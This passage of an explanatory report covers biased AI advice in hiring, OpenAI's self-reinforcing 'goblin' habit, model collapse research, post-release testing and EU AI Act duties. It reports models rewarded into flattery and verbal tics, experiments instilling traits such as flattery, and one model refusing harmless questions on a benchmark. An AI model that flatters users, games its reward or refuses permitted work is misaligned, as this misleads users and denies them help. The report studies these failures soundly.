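| Extreme bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Extreme bias against them | 0% | 9% |

"Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," said Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, in the University of Washington article. People may accept even obvious bias, since they still followed the extreme recommendations about nine times in ten. The recommendations also influenced people who rated them as poor.

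Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. Their choices were about 13 percentage points less stereotypical, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for bias training.

The task made it easy to follow the AI. The candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to disagree with its recommendation and could use it to break the tie. They earned $8.65 and would never have to work with the person they chose. An experienced recruiter with a clearly better candidate might resist more. But many real shortlists also contain candidates of similar quality, and using biased recommendations to choose between them would exclude many people over thousands of vacancies.

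Neither this experiment nor the one with faces completed the loop, because nobody trained a new model on the influenced answers. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that biased outputs already shape decisions, and that the results enter the data for the next model. This is plausible, particularly for an employer that trains a model on its own recruiters' choices. Its records would show the recruiters' decisions but not how far the old model had influenced them. But the paper is a commentary and does not measure such a loop. It cites evidence that many biases are stronger in newer language models, but that increase could have other causes.

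### From a single session to years of use

The hiring study took participants about 25 minutes. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether participants' bias lasted after the experiment, and they say this needs further research. The bias in the face task grew from one round to the next, but nobody knows whether it would have levelled off. The bias could also fade with practice. The first group, working alone, answered "more sad" 57 per cent of the time in the first round and 52 per cent in later ones.

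Short-term results can overstate or understate lasting effects. The sleep campaign's effect on late-night use fell by about three-quarters over eight weeks, so the first week's result greatly overstated the lasting effect. A recruiter who uses the same tool every day might learn to spot its mistakes, or might gradually stop forming an opinion before looking at its advice.

A better study would follow recruiters or doctors for a year or more and withhold the advice in randomly chosen cases, to see whether their unaided judgements had changed. It would also need a comparison group that did not use the tool, which will be harder to find as more workplaces adopt AI. For recommenders, *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* proposes giving vetted researchers access to platforms and measuring the effects each time the system is retrained.

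## Models trained on text that models wrote

In late 2025 ChatGPT started mentioning goblins more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The original cause was a reward with an unintended effect, as it was when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. This time, OpenAI thinks the habit also reinforced itself, because developers train models partly on text that models have written.

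### From a reward to a habit

ChatGPT users could choose between several personalities. One of them, Nerdy, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere.

The prompt explains part of this difference. OpenAI also compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

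OpenAI describes a loop that starts when training rewards a playful style. Some of the rewarded answers happen to mention goblins, and the model then mentions them more often in the answers it produces during training. Developers reuse some of these answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. That makes the model even more likely to mention goblins.

An invented example shows how a slight preference can grow. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers mention goblins, and a judge accepts 60 per cent of these answers and 50 per cent of the others. If each new model exactly reproduces the mix of answers the judge accepted, the odds that an answer mentions goblins rise by a fifth with each round of training. The share of answers that mention goblins reaches 6 per cent after 10 rounds, 28 per cent after 20 and 71 per cent after 30.

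The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that prompt. The same adjustable numbers produce both kinds of answer, so training that changes one can easily change the other.

OpenAI measured the reward's bias towards goblin mentions and the parallel rise in those mentions, and found many goblin examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It inferred that the Nerdy training caused the spread and that the reused answers reinforced it. Testing this would mean training the same model with and without the reward, and with and without the reused answers, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

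OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. The company therefore added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

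A word count alone isn't enough to identify a verbal tic, because some repetition is necessary. Technical writing, for instance, often has to repeat its terms. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs. OpenAI found that "raccoon" and "pigeon" were tics too, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

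### Refitting a curve to its own samples

Model collapse is a more general kind of damage that can occur when each model learns from its predecessor's output. In the simplest example, someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. They then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat the process.

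The variance of a curve is the average squared distance from its mean. Maximum likelihood measures this distance from the sample's own mean, which is a little closer to the numbers than the true mean is. On average, it therefore understates the variance by 1 per cent when the sample has 100 numbers:

expected variance after t generations = 0.99ᵗ × original variance

After 100 generations, about 37 per cent of the variance remains on average, but in half of all runs less than about 13 per cent remains. A few runs that keep much more pull up the average. Chance makes each estimate about 14 per cent too high or too low, and a rise of 14 per cent followed by a fall of 14 per cent leaves only 98 per cent of the original variance.

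Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance stops it from shrinking on average. But as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, the variance in each run still tends to zero. The number of generations this takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so with a million numbers instead of 100 it would take about 10,000 times as long.

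The mean also drifts, because each generation carries over the previous one's error and adds its own. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats this process as a random walk and finds that biased estimates speed up the collapse.

Rare cases vanish first because a sample can easily miss them. Suppose each model learns only how often each word occurs in 1,000 words written by the previous model. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in that sample. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. A word with a probability of 1 in 100 is missing from only about one sample in 23,000.

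For models of this kind, Suresh and colleagues proved that a word occurring c times in the original data has a probability of at least about 1 − e^(−c/k) of surviving k generations. After 100 generations, this minimum is 1 per cent for a word that occurred once and 63 per cent for a word that occurred 100 times.

### The 2024 experiment

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a standard collection of text. They then had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage, and trained the next generation on this output.

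The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10 per cent of it in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

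Shumailov and colleagues' use of beam search probably contributed, because it looks for the most probable continuation and so favours common phrases. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) had found that a model using beam search became 2.3 times as repetitive through such a loop. Training for five times as long in each round, so that the model fitted its data more closely, reduced this to 1.4 times. But the share of the model's five-word sequences copied straight from the training data then rose from 11 to 25 per cent.

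### Replacing old data or keeping it

The bell-curve example and the harsher version of the OPT experiment both discard the old data in every generation. Developers have little reason to do that, since the text people wrote before language models existed is still available. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two approaches: replacing the old data with model-written text, and keeping the old data and adding model-written text to it.

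They proved their main result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, errors add up and the expected squared error of generation n is n times that of the first. If all the data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise is therefore divided by i, and its squared error by i²:

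error of generation n = first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. The table sets the first model's error at 1. In the middle column, generation n discards the old data and produces new data totalling n times the original amount.

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with a growing amount | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
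| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

The middle column shows that the old data have to stay in the training set, and that more data isn't enough without them. Similarly, the urn in the policing example stabilized only if old balls stayed in it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. The models' error on test stories rose over the generations when new text replaced old, but stayed level or fell when text accumulated. In a model that generates faces, however, error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

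Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the popular account of model collapse is misleading. They found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers, and some of the definitions conflict. Shumailov and colleagues had proved that refitted bell curves end up, on average, infinitely far from the original, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the mean drifts, not because rare cases are lost. They think the most dramatic forms of collapse are easy to avoid, but that losing rare cases is a real danger. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent.

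Synthetic data can still do harm when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated data performs worse than one trained only on real data, and proposes weighting the data as a remedy. In the table's example, the error can end up 64 per cent higher than the first model's.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). They proved, also for a regression problem, that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. For example, if 1 per cent of the measurements used to estimate average height are synthetic and 10 centimetres too high, the estimate will be a millimetre too high however many measurements there are. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models can make the problem worse, although models beyond a certain size may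 reduce it.

These proofs are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data still helps.

### Rewritten and filtered text

Developers rarely train on a model's raw output, and how they produce and select synthetic text seems to matter a lot. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text. Models trained on one-third web pages rewritten by another model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training only on ordinary web text.

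Synthetic textbooks, which a model wrote from a few keywords, did worse, and training only on them gave a notably higher loss. The difference may arise because a rewritten page still contains what its human author knew. The study covers only models of up to 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and one generation of training, so it can't show what happens when later models rewrite pages that earlier ones wrote.

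Filtering synthetic data can add outside information. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a verifier, which could be a person or a stronger model, accepts or rejects each synthetic example before the next round of training. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. Its digits degraded severely without the filter, but with it they became about as sharp as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

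But the verifier's own errors limit the improvement. Yi and colleagues proved for linear regression that repeated filtering pulls the model towards the verifier's own estimate. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model reaches that estimate, but not the estimate itself. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. They found similar behaviour in the image generator and in a small language model that summarised news.

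Some developers use one language model to select training data for another. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to choose text written by language models over text written by people. A filter with that bias would tend to remove the human writing that protects against model collapse.

### Whether traits and social biases grow

Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare cases often concern marginalised groups, so losing them can make a model less fair. A bias could also grow, as the goblins did, if each model slightly exaggerates what it learned from the one before.

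The broadest test so far suggests that traits rarely grow when models train on text that earlier models wrote. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. Each model then produced training data for its successor. The models wrote documents in 270 trials, and the trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of them. It usually stayed level or faded. Growth was also rare when the models answered questions instead, and small changes could reverse it. In one case, the trait grew when training started with 24 examples of it but declined when training started with 26.

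Traits did grow reliably under direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one set of answers over another. In the main version, Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's, so the training kept pushing in the same direction. When they restarted each round from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. This suggests that the Nerdy reward did more to spread goblins than the reused text did, though OpenAI's models are much larger than those in these experiments.

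Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured social bias directly in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small language model on 27,752 real biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then on biographies it had written, for five generations. In one version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

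In the bias test, the model chose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap in the table combines the differences between the model's accuracy for men and for women across all professions. MMLU is a general knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Generation | Gender gap, completed biographies | MMLU | Gender gap, whole biographies | MMLU |
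|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real text only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

In the first version, the gap grew by almost half. In the second, it grew and then shrank almost to its original size, but by then the model scored no better than chance on MMLU. The bias may have shrunk only because the model had become worse at recognising anyone's profession.

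Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. In the first generation, the gap widened while MMLU scores hardly changed, which supports this conclusion. They also stress that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the first version. But they measured it on each generation's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that synthetic text is easier to predict.

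Restarting from the original model each time preserved general knowledge better, with MMLU scores staying above 37 per cent, but it did not prevent the bias. The gap was already 16 to 18 after one generation and ended at 18 to 19, so most of the increase came from the first exposure to synthetic text, and there is less evidence that it kept compounding. The measurements also varied considerably. In one of these runs, the gap fell from 17.4 to 14.2 in one generation and rose to 18.3 in the next.

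Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. In the version with completed biographies, SOFA, a score for gender stereotypes, doubled over five generations. On CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one without the stereotype, the share of stereotyped choices fell from 57.8 to 55.6 per cent. Roe and colleagues also mention a 2025 study in which political bias grew over repeated training of GPT-2, a much older model.

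Nobody has shown whether synthetic text helped cause the stronger biases in newer commercial models. To help trace such biases, Marin-Llobet and colleagues want companies to keep old models available and give researchers copies of models saved at successive stages of training. Researchers could use those copies to find the stage at which a bias grew, then check how much of the training text at that stage came from other models.

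## Testing, monitoring and legal duties after release

Developers' tests missed many of the failures described so far, which were discovered through complaints, sometimes weeks after release. Developers can find some such failures sooner by introducing changes gradually and by continuing to test a system while people use it. They can use both methods without knowing in advance whether an attacker, a software fault or a feedback loop will cause a failure.

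### Releasing a change in stages

Shadow running tests a new version of a system on real requests before anyone relies on it. Each request goes to both the old and new versions, but users see only the old version's answer. Engineers then compare the recorded answers. This would probably have exposed Equifax's date error, because the old and new code would have given many people different scores from the same credit records.

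Shadow running can't show how people respond to a new version, because nobody sees its answers. A lender could compare two models' risk estimates this way, but it would not learn whether applicants approved only by the new model would repay. A shadow copy of an agent that can use real tools might pay a supplier a second time, so engineers have to give it simulated tools, which may behave differently from the real ones.

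The next stage is often a canary release, in which a company gives the new version to perhaps 1 per cent of users, chosen at random, and compares them with everyone else over the same days. Holidays, news and outages affect both groups, so a clear difference between them probably comes from the new version. If the new version has a fault, most users are not exposed to it.

A small test group can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 1,000 test users will encounter it, and a 5 per cent chance that none of 3,000 will. A company also has to measure the right thing. Users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to like it, so their approval did not reveal the problem to OpenAI.

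### Why small faults escape

Suppose a coding agent completes 60 per cent of its tasks, and a faulty update lowers this to 57 per cent. Scores vary by chance, so the developer needs enough tasks to tell a real fall from normal variation. A common standard accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, each version has to attempt about this many independent tasks:

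n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and 80 per cent power. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, halving the gap requires about four times as many tasks.

| Fall in success rate | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 380 |
| 60% to 57% | 4,200 |
| 60% to 59% | 38,000 |
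| 60% to 59.84% | 1.5 million |

The last row represents a fault that lowers scores by 20 points on 0.8 per cent of requests, and so lowers the average by only 0.16 points. Anthropic's router initially misdirected that share of requests in 2025. The tasks also have to be independent. If 4,200 tasks come from ten software projects, an agent that does badly on one project may fail hundreds of tasks together, so the test is weaker than one with 4,200 independent tasks.

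Running both versions on the same tasks helps because differences in task difficulty cancel out. If the two versions get different results on 12 per cent of tasks, about 1,000 tasks are enough to detect the three-point fall.

Separating the results by server can help much more. Engineers can then detect a 20-point drop with about 95 requests from the faulty servers and 95 from the others. The faulty servers handle 0.8 per cent of traffic, so they receive 95 requests in roughly every 12,000. But engineers have to record which server handled each request and think to compare them. If they also compare devices, languages and so on, 100 such comparisons will produce about five false alarms.

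### Average scores and consistency

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose each answers 97 per cent of questions correctly, but one always fails on the same 3 per cent, while the other has a 3 per cent chance of failing each time it answers a question. If someone asks every question 16 times, the first model will answer 97 per cent of them correctly all 16 times, and the second only about 61 per cent.

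*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answered 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four, and those in each group test the same skill with different details. The researchers put each question to each model six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 attempts right if it tried each question in a group four times.

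| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but they got all 16 attempts right in only 86 per cent of groups on average. Small differences between models on single attempts became large when all 16 had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on all 16, though about four points of that gap came from Opus refusing harmless questions.

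The average alone would not have predicted these results. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over all attempts, it would have been right on all 16 in only 70 per cent of groups. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. Asking several times and taking the most common answer could reduce the second kind of error but not the first.

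A test that gives a model several chances can hide a serious decline. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for all 16 attempts fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent, but it still got at least one of the 16 right in nearly every group.

The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering about 91 per cent of the sample questions correctly, and the researchers did not test whether one person would answer the same question correctly 16 times. The researchers tested the models without tools or a harness, so a deployed system could be more or less consistent than the model it uses.

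### Watching the live system

In continuous evaluation, a developer regularly sends tasks with known answers through the live system, by the same route as users' requests. This can reveal a fault in the serving stack or an unannounced change to a supplier's model. However, a daily test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Lowering the risk to 0.1 per cent would reduce the number to about one every three years, but detecting the three-point fall would then take about 9,200 tasks per version instead of 4,200.

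Accuracy can also stay level while something else gets worse. Bajaj cites a 2026 study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 86 and 88 per cent over five rounds of evaluation, while the variety of its output fell 6.5-fold. Bajaj separates failures that monitoring an available signal could have revealed from those that no available signal could have revealed. Most of the failures in the collection that involved model drift, integration or evaluation were of the first kind.

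Drift alarms don't need correct answers. They compare recent inputs with the training data and alert the developer when the two differ too much. One common measure in lending is the population stability index:

PSI = the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) over all groups

Here pᵢ is the share of applicants in group i in the training data, and qᵢ is their share now. If the share of applicants under 25 doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, the index is 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable, so even this change would not trigger an alert.

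The alarm measures change, which may be harmless. A marketing campaign could trigger it without making the model less accurate. A recession could make the same kinds of applicants more likely to default without triggering it, and the lender would find out only when loans went bad. A single fraudster sends too few applications to affect the index. The alarm may also miss a feedback loop, because once a model is performatively stable, its data stop changing even if its decisions are harmful.

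### A group without the model

A developer can measure a model's effect by exempting a randomly chosen group of people from its decisions. Suppose a bank's model sets interest rates, but 2 per cent of borrowers get a standard rate instead. If defaults rise from 5 to 7 per cent among borrowers with model-set rates but stay at 5 per cent in the standard-rate group, the model's rates are the likely cause. If defaults rise equally in both groups, the cause is probably something else, such as a recession.

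Detecting this two-point difference with 80 per cent power requires nearly 1,000 borrowers on the standard rate, or about 48,000 borrowers in all. The outcomes of those on the standard rate are also useful for training, because the model's rates can't have caused them to default. Discarding or reweighting records, as in the policing example, corrects for how often a system selects a case, but not for how its decision affects the outcome.

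A comparison group that doesn't receive a system's recommendations or predictions may still be affected by them. On a video site, people who receive no personal recommendations will still see videos that became popular because the system recommended them to others, so the comparison underestimates the recommender's effect. In medicine, withholding predictions may also be unethical once doctors have good evidence that the predictions help patients.

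### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and lending. The European Commission's *Article 15* text covers adversarial examples, software interactions and bias feedback loops. It requires such systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, especially those due to "their interaction with natural persons or other systems". Developers must include measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

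For systems that continue to learn after release, developers must remove or minimise the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This part of the law seems narrower than the problem. It's unclear whether it covers a lender that retrains its model twice a year and releases each one as a new version. It probably doesn't cover a hiring model that stays the same while recruiters pick up its bias.

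Article 15 sets no minimum score. Providers have to state a system's accuracy and how they measured it, but an average score over single attempts could hide the kind of inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues found. The Commission is supposed to encourage better benchmarks.

The list of attacks in Article 15 includes poisoned training data as well as adversarial examples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more detailed taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. For predictive models, it covers evasion (which includes adversarial examples), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative models, it also covers attacks through the software supply chain, harmful prompts from users, and indirect prompt injection. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but it requires systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, which should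 cover prompt injection. The NIST taxonomy deals only with attacks, so it does not cover the Equifax error or a lender's feedback loop.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

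Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether routine retraining counts as a significant change could matter a great deal for feedback loops. Cars come under separate vehicle law, so Article 15 does not apply directly to their sign-recognition systems.

The 2026 regulation also made it easier to look for bias. A developer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group, but European law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Companies that develop or use AI may now process such data, under strict safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This permission does not require anyone to look for bias.

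### Reporting serious incidents

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

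The provider must then investigate. During the investigation, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes until it has told the authorities. Without this rule, engineers might immediately reverse the change behind a serving-stack fault and lose the conditions that produced the error.

This procedure works poorly for harms that build up slowly. The deletion of a database has an obvious time and victim, but a lender may refuse creditworthy people for years without anyone noticing an incident. Even visible cases can be hard to classify, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies uniform application of the serious-incident threshold as a key difficulty.

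It is also unclear how much the duty requires today. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the postponement did not cover the chapter on incident reporting. But it did cover the rules that define high-risk systems. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover reporting, so a provider whose system is already on the market may not have to report incidents unless it later changes the design. The law required the Commission to publish guidance on reporting by August 2025, but the Commission had still not published the final version in summer 2026.

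A separate rule covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of those that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Freshfields.

### What incident databases count

Public databases depend mostly on cases that somebody has already published. Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, with which the European Commission wants to align its own approach, gathers cases mainly from news coverage. The number of incidents in such a collection depends on at least four things:

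recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share published

Suppose a chatbot causes harm in one conversation in a million, people notice half of these cases, and 2 per cent of those reach the news and are recorded in an incident database. A billion conversations then produce 1,000 harmful cases and ten recorded incidents. If use triples and the developer halves the failure rate, the database will gain 15 incidents over the next period of the same length, even though each conversation is less likely to cause harm.

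The counts are just as unreliable for comparing causes. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but a rejected applicant may never learn that a biased model was responsible, and a successful adversarial example may look like an ordinary mistake. An incident database could therefore contain many more software accidents than feedback loops even if the loops harmed more people.

Aviation authorities can calculate accidents per million flights because they know how many flights there are. Compulsory reporting would tell regulators about more of the serious AI incidents, but they could calculate a comparable rate only if companies also disclosed how many decisions each system makes. For slow harms such as wrongly refused loans, regulators would also need audits to find the cases that nobody reports.
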